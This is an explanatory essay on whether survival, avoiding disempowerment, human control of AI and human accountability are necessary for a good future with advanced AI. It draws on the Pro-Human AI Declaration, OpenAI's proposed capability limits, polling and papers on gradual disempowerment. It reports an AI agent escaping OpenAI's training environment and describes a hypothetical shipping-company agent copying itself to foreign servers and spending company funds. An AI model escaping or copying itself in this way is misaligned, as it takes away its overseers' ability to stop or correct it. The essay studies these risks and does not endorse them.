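# Survival, human control and human accountability as conditions for a good future with advanced AI

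## The claim and who makes it

"Advanced AI" often means computer systems that match people at most intellectual work, and "superintelligence" means systems that far exceed them. Many people hold that a future with such systems can be good only if humanity survives, people keep a real say in how their lives go, and humans never permanently lose the ability to direct or stop the systems. Some add that when an AI system makes an important decision, a human must be accountable for it, which means explaining the decision, justifying it, and facing consequences if the justification fails.

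Suppose that in 2060 a country of ten million people has left the planning of its hospitals to AI systems. Hardly anyone dies in childbirth, incomes have tripled, and parliament can switch the systems off by a simple vote but has never wanted to. One winter the systems close the maternity ward in a mountain town. A woman there goes into labour and loses her child on the way to the next hospital, forty kilometres away. She asks why the ward closed. The health minister did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Neither can the hospital's director or the firm that built the systems, and no court will hear her case because nobody broke a rule.

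The systems save many more children than the old ministry did, so someone who judges a society by how its people fare may conclude that nothing is missing from this country and that the woman had bad luck in a very good place. Money would help her, and a public fund could pay it without anyone explaining anything. But she asked for an answer from somebody whom she or a judge could press if the answer was poor, and the country has no such person. People disagree about whether that absence spoils an otherwise good future or only makes bad decisions more likely.

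Those who think it does spoil the future hold a claim with four parts. A future with advanced AI is good only if

- humans do not go extinct;
- people in general do not lose effective influence over the decisions that shape their lives (disempowerment, which can come about gradually and without anyone seizing power);
- humans do not permanently lose control of AI systems; and
- humans remain accountable for what AI systems decide.

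The words "only if" make these necessary conditions. A future that fails any of the four is not good on this view, though one that meets them all could still be cruel or dull.

The claim treats human control and human accountability as separate conditions, which requires that neither guarantee the other. Its defenders hold that people could still answer for AI systems after losing the ability to stop them, and that somebody might hold the off-switch and answer to no one. If accountability always required control, listing control as the third condition would be redundant, and if control always brought accountability, listing accountability as the fourth would be too.

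Even then, the fourth condition needs its own argument, because many things can exist apart from control without being necessary for a good future. The country with the closed ward may be a future that meets the first three conditions and fails only the fourth. An obvious objection is that a parliament that cannot find out why a ward closed does not really control its hospitals. Whether the objection works depends on what "control" means.

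### Two kinds of control

Operational control is the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI system. A technician who can shut down the hospital planner, and can count on it to stay shut down, has operational control of it.

Collective control is people's ability to set and change the course of their society through their institutions. Citizens have it, for example, when they can decide by vote or by law how much of their hospital service is run by AI systems, and can change that decision ten years later.

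Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. In September 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) connects the escape with the company's decision to pause work on its most capable models. OpenAI's operational control over the agent was incomplete for a time, but no electorate lost any power as a result.

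Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worries about the reverse case. In remarks from September 2026, which appear in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two catastrophes to avoid. Humanity might lose control of the future to AI altogether, or too few people might hold extraordinary power, as when one person or company uses a very powerful AI system to impose a worldview on everyone else. In the second case, that person or company has full operational control, but collective control has been lost by everyone else.

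### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Two texts from 2026 state such conditions most plainly, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the closer of the two to the four-part claim. A coalition wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute announced the declaration on 4 March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

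The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and control and company accountability fall under different ones. The heading "Keeping Humans in Charge" opens with the sentence "Humanity must remain in control" and adds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The Declaration also calls for mechanisms that let operators promptly shut down powerful systems. Under the principle called "Meaningful Human Control", humans should have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. Philosophers use that phrase for a more exact standard, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands their role.

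The last section, "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies", requires that AI "must not be able to act as a liability shield" for those who deploy it. It calls for developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects, inadequate safety controls and misrepresenting what their systems can do. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. When a system does harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why as well as who is responsible".

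Most of this is liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. A company can meet that duty by paying, without explaining anything. Only the "Failure Transparency" principle, about finding out why harm occurred, clearly applies to the woman from the mountain town, and it is the principle her country most plainly breaches.

The headings on control and accountability also overlap. Under control, the drafters include independent oversight of highly autonomous systems when it is not obvious that anyone can control them. The overseers would have real authority to understand, prohibit and override these systems, and companies would have a duty to be honest about what their systems can do. An overseer who can question a company and forbid its product provides much of what accountability requires. Collective control appears mostly under a third heading, on concentration of power, where the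 drafters ask for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, and rule out development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future".

The coalition wants both control and accountability but doesn't explain in its text how they are related. For example, it doesn't say whether a company that kept its systems under perfect control would be even partly accountable. The preamble refers to those who wield technological power being "accountable to human values and needs". This uses "accountable" loosely, since values cannot ask questions or impose a penalty. Accountability needs a forum, meaning a person or body, such as a court or a parliament, to whom someone owes an account. The text also doesn't use the word "extinction", although the coalition attacks an "influential fringe" in the preamble that would alter or replace humanity.

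In the ratified text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so its 900 signatures don't show that every signatory endorses each principle. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, remarked when signing that some provisions on liability frameworks would need elaboration before they could become policy, but it made no such remark about the provisions on human control.

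### OpenAI's condition

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, states a narrower condition in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose two principles for standards that the leading AI laboratories would share. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. The second is that a laboratory should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold of capability.

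Their reason for the limits is that even perfectly aligned AI, roughly AI that does what people intend, might be impossible for humans to control if it were far beyond human understanding. This makes control more than a way to make AI systems behave well. Altman and Brockman would seem to reject a future in which flawless systems ran everything for people's benefit but nobody could understand or overrule them. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and they want every frontier laboratory to commit to the same.

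Altman and Brockman write almost nothing about who answers to whom. They say a laboratory must demonstrate its safeguards, but not who would receive the demonstration, question it or reject it. They accept that applying the standards will take judgment, but don't specify whose. On the day the post was published, Constantin noted that it names no one to check compliance, sets no consequence for a laboratory that breaks the rules, and gives no figure for the first limit. A Greek report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), adds that the role of governments is also left open. Neither "accountable" nor "liable" occurs in the post. The word "answer" occurs once, where Altman and Brockman call the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence one "that society must answer". This gives society a decision to make, which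 is a matter of collective control, but doesn't identify anyone whom society could question.

Outsiders would find it hard to check the measure Altman and Brockman favour. They want to base the thresholds on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, and to make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores because they rest on the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. This is a problem of missing accountability, though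 they do not call it that.

None of this shows that OpenAI opposes accountability. In September the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, and reporting an incident is a first step towards accounting for it. The same month, Altman said that he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* commits the company to keeping powerful systems subject to human control and, separately, to spreading power broadly. But when OpenAI's leaders stated the condition on which superintelligence may exist at all, they named control rather than accountability.

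Altman made similar claims in his own posts that November. Early in the month, he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. On 30 November he added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced in full, he called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

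The word "cede" fits a handover, in which people give decisions to AI systems and cannot take them back, better than it fits delegation, in which they can. The imaginary country has only delegated, since its parliament can switch the hospital planner off tomorrow. By Altman's standard the country has probably done nothing wrong, unless the planner is so far beyond the citizens' understanding that parliament's power to switch it off is no longer real.

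### What the public said it wanted

The Future of Life Institute also sponsored a poll to accompany the Declaration. *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In the survey, 80% wanted humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight, clear limits and corporate accountability, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated development. Support for human control was 89% among Kamala Harris voters and 73% among Trump voters.

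Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) contains the exact questions. Respondents read pairs of opposed statements and chose the one they agreed with more. For the 80% result, Statement A said that AI should serve people and not replace them. It also called for "real control" by humans over powerful systems, honest claims about AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, and rights over personal data, and said that AI companies should "be held accountable when systems cause harm". Statement B favored fast progress, few upfront restrictions, narrow liability and letting markets decide what works.

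Two other pairs came closer to asking about one thing at a time:

| Subject of the pair | Statement A, in brief | Chose A | Chose B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People decide what to delegate, understand the system and can stop it | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Responsibility for harms | Builders are responsible and cannot use AI to dodge blame or legal duty | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Everything together | Humans in charge, with limits, privacy, child protection and company accountability | 80% | 10% | 10% |

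The Declaration's web page puts the 80% figure beneath the line "Americans chose human control over speed by 8 to 1". That line does not quite describe their choice, because Statement A combined human control with company accountability. A voter who wants AI systems under human control but does not care whether companies answer to anyone would pick Statement A. So would one who wants companies to explain and pay when their systems hurt people but does not mind if nobody can stop the systems, because Statement B offers narrow liability. A voter who would refuse any future that lacked either would also pick it. The 80% could consist of any one of these groups or any mixture of them.

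The separate questions narrow this down only a little. If 77% chose the control statement and 72% the responsibility statement, then at least 49% chose both (77 + 72 − 100) and at most 72% did. So between 5% and 28% of the sample chose the control statement but not the responsibility statement. Each statement also combined several ideas. The control statement included honesty by builders, and the responsibility statement included "real oversight". The alternative to the responsibility statement would still "focus on real negligence and fraud", so the 15% who preferred it were not rejecting corporate accountability altogether.

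The institute also asked people to rate individual principles. About 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, 73% that developers and deployers should bear legal liability for defects and inadequate safety controls, and 77% that it should be possible to determine why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. These ratings measure support for each principle separately. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and someone who wants two things may still accept one if they can't have both.

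None of the institute's paired statements made people choose between control without accountability and accountability without control, so they don't show whether the public would accept either. A pollster would have to offer that choice. The options could be a country where parliament can stop the AI systems but no one can answer for them, and a country where named officials must explain every decision in court but nobody can stop the systems.

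## Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

The first three conditions of the four-part claim rule out extinction, disempowerment and loss of control, and extinction would entail the other two. If no humans are alive, nobody can influence decisions or stop an AI system. Keeping effective influence, the second condition, therefore requires survival, the first. Survival is still worth listing separately, because much more has to go wrong for everyone to die than for people to lose influence or control.

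*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. Evidence that AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war is not enough. The paper also distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, after which humans may live on but can no longer restore a viable future.

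### A switch nobody can afford to use

Disempowerment and loss of control don't imply extinction, since people can be alive and powerless. Nor does either of them guarantee the other.

In an imagined 2090, the country with the closed maternity ward has AI systems running its electricity grid and food warehouses as well as its hospitals. The last people who could balance the grid by hand retired twenty years earlier. Parliament still has its off-switch. Engineers test it on one district every spring, and it has never failed. But the government estimates that a national shutdown would leave the cities without water by the third day. Parties no longer campaign on how much of the country the systems should run, because every voter knows that this cannot change.

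Parliament has operational control here, since it can stop any system it likes, but the citizens have lost collective control. The second condition is about effective influence, and a threat that nobody could bear to carry out has no effect. This is true even if parliament could accept the consequences of a shutdown and simply prefers not to. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off-switch may not be enough.

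The case works only if the switch has two positions. If parliament could also order the systems to reopen a ward or spend more on small towns, it would still be governing, and the systems would be its civil service.

Suppose a shipping company's AI agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad one Monday. The company's engineers can neither direct nor stop it, and it keeps rerouting containers and paying for its servers from the company's account. On Wednesday a court freezes the account. Hosting firms in two countries delete the copies they find, and the last one is gone by Sunday night. A month later a parliamentary committee questions the company's director. Nobody had operational control of the agent for almost a week, but the court and the parliament kept all their powers and used them. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 was a real example of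 this pattern.

Humans could permanently lose control of an AI system without being disempowered. For example, a harmless program might copy itself from one old computer to another forever, faster than anyone could delete it. This would be a minor nuisance. If the program ran the army and the food supply instead, people would have very little influence left. The third condition is therefore too strict as it stands, and makes sense only for AI systems on which a society's course depends.

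| If this happens | Extinction? | Disempowerment? | Permanent loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | – | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Not necessarily | – | Not necessarily: the off-switch may still work |
| Permanent loss of control | Not necessarily | Only if the systems matter enough | – |

### Gradual disempowerment

The country in 2090 reached that point without a coup or a rebellion by its machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen to everyone. It argues that large institutions serve people, if sometimes badly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought to function, so they have had to take some account of what people need and want.

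Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what workers want. As AI systems replace workers and take over business decisions, wages shrink as a share of income. People who live on wages then account for a smaller share of spending, so production follows their wishes less closely.

Culture has also depended on people, because songs, news and beliefs spread only if people make them and pass them on. An idea that ruins the lives of everyone who holds it is therefore unlikely to last. That check weakens once AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and perhaps much of what other AI systems read. Some of this material may also be designed to exploit human weaknesses.

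A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If it mistreats them for long, they may stop working or refuse to shoot at a crowd. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, with AI systems in its offices and army, has less to fear from unhappy citizens. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage over a government that ignored the results.

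These changes reinforce each other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument, that economic power shapes politics and culture, while cultural shifts change how people vote and spend. AI systems may also pursue institutions' existing bad goals more efficiently. None of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner. Each replacement can be a sensible decision by a manager who wants lower costs, and a manager who refuses may lose to a competitor who doesn't.

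Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but hold a shrinking share of the power, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even what they need to live. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, so gradual disempowerment is a possible route to extinction as well as a danger in itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path, from AI systems that displace workers to people who cannot afford to survive. The paper uses the term "gradual loss of control" for this path, although each of the AI systems involved could still be easy to switch off.

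The argument assumes that people will put up with gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they probably won't. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds the process up and leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organised resistance. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, asks why people couldn't deal with gradual problems as they appear, even though a coup or an AI takeover may succeed before anybody can react.

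People have often fought over new machines, which supports Jedlička's objection. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies worked because someone needed the strikers, the taxpayers and the soldiers. If AI systems have already replaced them, a strike puts no pressure on anyone. His objection is strong for the early years of the process and much weaker for the later ones, so a lot depends on whether people get angry before they are replaced.

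### Would an AI representative for everyone help?

Another objection is that although people will fall behind the speed of machines, they would keep their influence if each had an AI representative aligned with their own wishes. It could read every planning notice, negotiate with the electricity company and warn its owner about a bad law. Representatives might also strike bargains with one another that millions of people could never organise, and good ones would presumably notice gradual disempowerment and tell their owners to do something about it.

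Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposed remedies, but they don't think delegates solve the problem. In the June post *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) observes that states and corporations, like individuals, are agents that pursue goals, and that they will have AI systems too.

Kulveit thinks that individuals would lose power to corporations even if a law stopped corporations from using AI systems more powerful than anyone else's. A corporation can design its AI systems to share information and follow one plan. Citizens have different aims, so their representatives may struggle to act together even when all of them would benefit. His best guess is that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

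This reply shows that loyal representatives may not be enough, but not that they would fail. Citizens already have trouble acting together against companies, yet they sometimes manage it through unions and parties. AI representatives might be better at forming unions than people are. Kulveit's argument also casts doubt on his own remedy, a state that empowers people, because he expects the state to be one of the institutions that drift away from citizens. People would need to build such a state while they still have the influence to do so.

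*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and asks whether giving decisions to AI systems is bad at all. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that an aligned AI system could do better on every count, and that refusing to give it control might be a grave mistake. It adds that such a system "could increase our effective control of the situation". This claim makes more sense if control means achieving one's aims than if it means making the decisions oneself.

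### What control is and how people lose it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who write about losing control of AI rarely say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wins the lottery didn't control the win, because nobody can win the lottery reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever anyone does.

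The authors separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or even an AI. A delivery company, for example, sets the goal of getting parcels to people on time, and its system includes trucks, drivers and managers. To be in control, the company needs four things:

- It must be able to set goals and change them later.
- It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly finds out what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
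- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as snow or a broken truck. The authors call this "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby.
- The goals of its parts must fit together. If drivers earn a bonus for saving fuel, they may start arriving late.

Control is lost when one of the four fails, and AI can contribute to any of these failures. Recommendation systems can draw people into radical politics and away from goals that served them better. An AI system that selects the news can distort what people believe is happening, so they react to the wrong thing. AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm a court that has no time to examine it all. In the Netherlands, AI wrongly flagged benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, which conflicted with the goals of the agency that used it.

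In the court example, the judges have lost some control simply because there is too much to check, although no AI system has taken control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that this can happen with systems far below superintelligence. They think such losses have been possible for a long time.

They also insist that control comes in levels and belongs to a particular entity. An entity can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, or lose it while another entity keeps it. In the cases above, the shipping company lost control of its agent for a week, but the country it operated in kept control of its laws. In 2090 parliament can still act on any single system but can no longer adopt the goal of running the country differently. When the entity is a whole society, control in their sense comes close to collective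 control. Operational control of AI systems is then one means among others, and they don't require it.

A difficulty with the definition is that people can settle for modest goals. If a village wants only to win the regional football league, and trains hard and wins it, the village is in control at that level even if AI systems decide everything else. It has no control at any higher level, but we can't say whether humanity is in control until someone specifies which goals humanity ought to be able to set. The definition's exclusion of foregone conclusions is more helpful. If AI systems would keep people safe and rich whatever the people did, people would no more control their safety and wealth than they control the sunrise.

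Control over AI may not always be good. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2022 paper in which Nyholm argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Some kinds of control over AI systems might therefore be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control over AI systems.

Nyholm's comparison with slavery has force only if AI systems can be wronged, which is quite uncertain. It also applies only to operational control, not to collective control, because a society can govern itself without owning anybody. Still, if he is right, a good future could include some AI systems that nobody is entitled to direct or shut down, and the third condition would have to allow for them.

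### When disempowerment is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way to restore it. People might survive and even prosper in that condition. Losing influence for ten years and then regaining it would be bad, but it doesn't meet the definition because it would hardly spoil the whole future.

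They describe three steps to permanent disempowerment: important authority passes to AI systems, people's ability to act for themselves wears away, and then the realistic ways of getting it back disappear. People who can still overrule the systems, replace them or revise the arrangement through their institutions have not been permanently disempowered, however much they have delegated.

By this test, what matters is whether the country in 2090 could return to human control, which the existence of the off-switch doesn't settle. If it could train new grid engineers, reopen a few control rooms and move one region at a time onto human management over fifteen years, its citizens have lost their influence only temporarily. If the only teachers are AI systems that have stopped teaching, the loss may be permanent. A society could also give up its ability to regain control on purpose, through a handover,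 though gradual disempowerment doesn't require such a decision.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat prevention and recovery separately. For prevention they write

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control(t) for society's combined ability to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. The gap G grows whenever the first increases faster than the second. Since nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, the formula is shorthand, and the authors warn that a growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. A society could have a small gap and still have no way back, as the country in 2090 might if its switch worked perfectly and nobody could live without the machines.

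A recovery that takes fifteen years and some hardship seems "realistic", and one that takes three centuries and kills a third of the population does not, but people will disagree about cases in between. Those living through the process may also not notice when it becomes too late to turn back. Even so, the criterion improves the second condition, which should require, as the third does, that the loss be permanent.

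### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Researchers can study how AI assistants affect the people who talk to them, though they can't yet observe a disempowered civilisation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

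The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each. One example is a user who lets the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and seems to send them unchanged.

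One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The main results were:

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
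| Signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each of the first two occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The team found no conversation in which someone had clearly adopted a distorted value judgment. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

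These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day the first would come to about 76,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not establish why. Users also gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They may like having an assistant confirm their suspicions, for example that their neighbours are spying on them.

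The figures for actual harm are probably too low, as the paper notes, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so. The rates for severe cases are also less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rater who confuses "moderate" with "severe" is still within one level. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors could change their rate a lot.

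None of this measures the civilisational disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which Sharma and colleagues themselves describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Sharma and colleagues' definition would count a prisoner as empowered if he understood his situation and acted on his own values within it. A population could meet that definition while AI systems ran its economy and government. Conversely, a man who lets Claude write his love letters may count as disempowered, but he still has his job and his vote. Eliminating all the severe conversations would not make states any less able to do without their citizens.

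The authors suggest a connection. Before AI systems replace people outright, teams of people and AI assistants will probably outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams pass on the assistant's judgments as their own, work that shapes the economy and culture will express human values less and less. This prediction is plausible, but a week of conversations cannot confirm it.

### A comfortable disempowerment

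Some people expect humanity to be permanently disempowered, and think this may be rather pleasant. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes this as a likely outcome if companies soon build AI systems that can develop technology without human help. Humanity would survive and live as well as its small share of resources allowed, but would never again be in charge.

The argument is that keeping humanity alive would take a tiny fraction of advanced AI systems' resources, so they would only need to care a little to do it. They might care that much because they had learned from human writing. Similarly, most people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would not let it die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. People make factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of getting something they want from the animals. Advanced AI systems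 would need nothing from humans, so they would not have that reason to treat humans badly.

A small amount of care from AI systems may be a fragile basis for human survival. One commenter on the essay points out that if the systems cared slightly less, humanity would die out, and if they cared slightly more, they would share power. Another notes that leaving the Earth a sliver of sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for a future AI as giving away a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, and billionaires don't generally send strangers money. The author concedes that the argument fails without some minimal alignment. The essay gives no probability, and its use of "likely" rests mostly on how little an AI would give up by being kind.

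This outcome might not even meet the first condition, survival. The author accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The author would count that as a future for humanity, but under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humans would have gone extinct in the meantime.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even if life were comfortable, humanity would get only a tiny part of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. With so little matter for computation, no person could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AI systems in charge. In the very distant future, when energy and matter run short, human lives and societies would have to end sooner. The author would rather wait a thousand years to build such systems than give all this away within ten.

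On this view, disempowerment is mainly a loss of resources. The author doesn't think people would also have to lose their freedom, because everyone already lives under the laws of physics, which don't make anyone's choices for them, and a superintelligence could govern just as unobtrusively. But unlike physics, a ruler whom nobody can remove, even a kind one, makes decisions such as which maternity wards to close. One commenter worries that if AI systems preserve humanity, people won't get to choose what "existence" means, and it might turn out to mean storage space for a scan of their brains. More resources, such as a larger share of the galaxies, would not give them that choice.

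## What it is to be accountable

People use "accountable" so loosely that the fourth condition can sound like a demand for good behaviour in general. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls accountability a "golden concept" that nobody can be against and compares the word to a dustbin of good intentions. He wanted a definition narrow enough for an observer to establish whether an official or agency was accountable at all.

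Bovens stays close to the word's origins in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Today the authorities owe the account to citizens, but one party still gives it to another. Bovens therefore treats accountability as a relationship between the two parties.

### The parts of the relationship

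A relationship counts as accountability, on his definition, if it has seven parts:

1. There is an actor and a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation to the forum.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify something.
4. What the actor must explain is its own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgment.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, and even a single journalist can be a forum. The forum need not have given the actor its powers. A court, for example, can hear a case against a surgeon it didn't appoint. The obligation may be formal, like a summons, or it may be informal or self-imposed, as when a company volunteers for an audit. A press release to the general public isn't enough, because no particular person or body is in a position to reply.

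The seventh part requires only that consequences be possible. An auditor who approves a ministry's books for thirty years in a row still holds the ministry to account, because she could refuse to sign. Bovens counts fines and prison as consequences, but also a minister's resignation, a ruined career, or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but parliament can act on what they find. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens keeps them because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information.

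Accountability differs from consultation because actors give an account after they have acted. A health ministry that asks townspeople about a plan to close their maternity ward has consulted them, but it is accountable only if someone can make it defend the closure later. Officials who expect to be questioned may still decide more carefully.

Most public bodies face several forums with different standards. A hospital may have to satisfy parliament, the courts, auditors and a medical tribunal, and patient groups may want an account too, although they often cannot impose consequences. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The opposite is the problem of many hands, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders can't tell who made it. A forum can then call the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens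 thinks the last option is the fairest, but it requires the forum to find out what each person did.

He also regards accountability as a form of control, because a forum that can question and punish an actor can influence what the actor does. Control is broader, since orders and subsidies also influence people without requiring them to justify anything. He means control over people and organisations. A parliament that holds a company to account has some power over the company, even when the company has no operational control of its AI agent.

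### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

Suppose an automatic ferry hits a pier one night and injures twelve passengers. A technician had skipped a sensor check that afternoon and lied about it in the maintenance book. He emigrates before anybody finds out. The company's insurer pays the passengers within a month. The ferry's log contains every sensor reading and steering command from the crossing. In the spring the company's director, who had done nothing careless, appears before a public inquiry.

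The faulty sensor caused the crash but is not accountable to anyone. The technician is to blame, and would be even if nobody ever discovered that he had missed the check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes judging someone morally responsible as, roughly, attributing certain powers and capacities to them and seeing their behaviour as arising from these in the right way. This does not require a forum. The technician becomes accountable only when someone can make him answer for the missed check. The director is accountable without being blameworthy, since the inquiry can ask her why the ferry sailed with nobody at the wheel and may decide that her reasons were good.

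The insurer's payment settled the company's liability without anyone explaining anything. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on the philosopher Gary Watson's work, also separates answerability from liability. It adds that people who demand an answer must be ready to listen to it. If the inquiry had decided to dismiss the director before she spoke, it would have punished her without holding her to account.

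The log shows how the crash happened in more detail than the director could give. But the passengers also want to know why the company thought it acceptable to sail without a crew, which isn't in the log. An AI system that could discuss its steering decisions in plain English would be more helpful, though it still couldn't answer for the company's decision to rely on it. Bovens makes a similar point about open government, that publishing information helps a forum but isn't accountability unless a forum examines it.

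Philosophers often use "accountability" in another sense. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argues that people have three distinct conceptions of responsibility, and Shoemaker (2015) argues that each requires its own set of capacities. Roughly, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character. They are answerable for it if it makes sense to ask for their reasons, and accountable for it if it makes sense to be angry with them about how they treated others. In a reply with the same main title, Smith (2012) defends a single unified account.

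Shoemaker's "accountability" is closer to blameworthiness than to anything in Bovens's list. His distinction is still useful because it separates anger from the demand for reasons. The ferry passengers might be angry with the technician and want reasons from the director. When an AI system makes a harmful decision, there may be no person who deserves anger, but there may still be someone to question.

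### The Medicare portal

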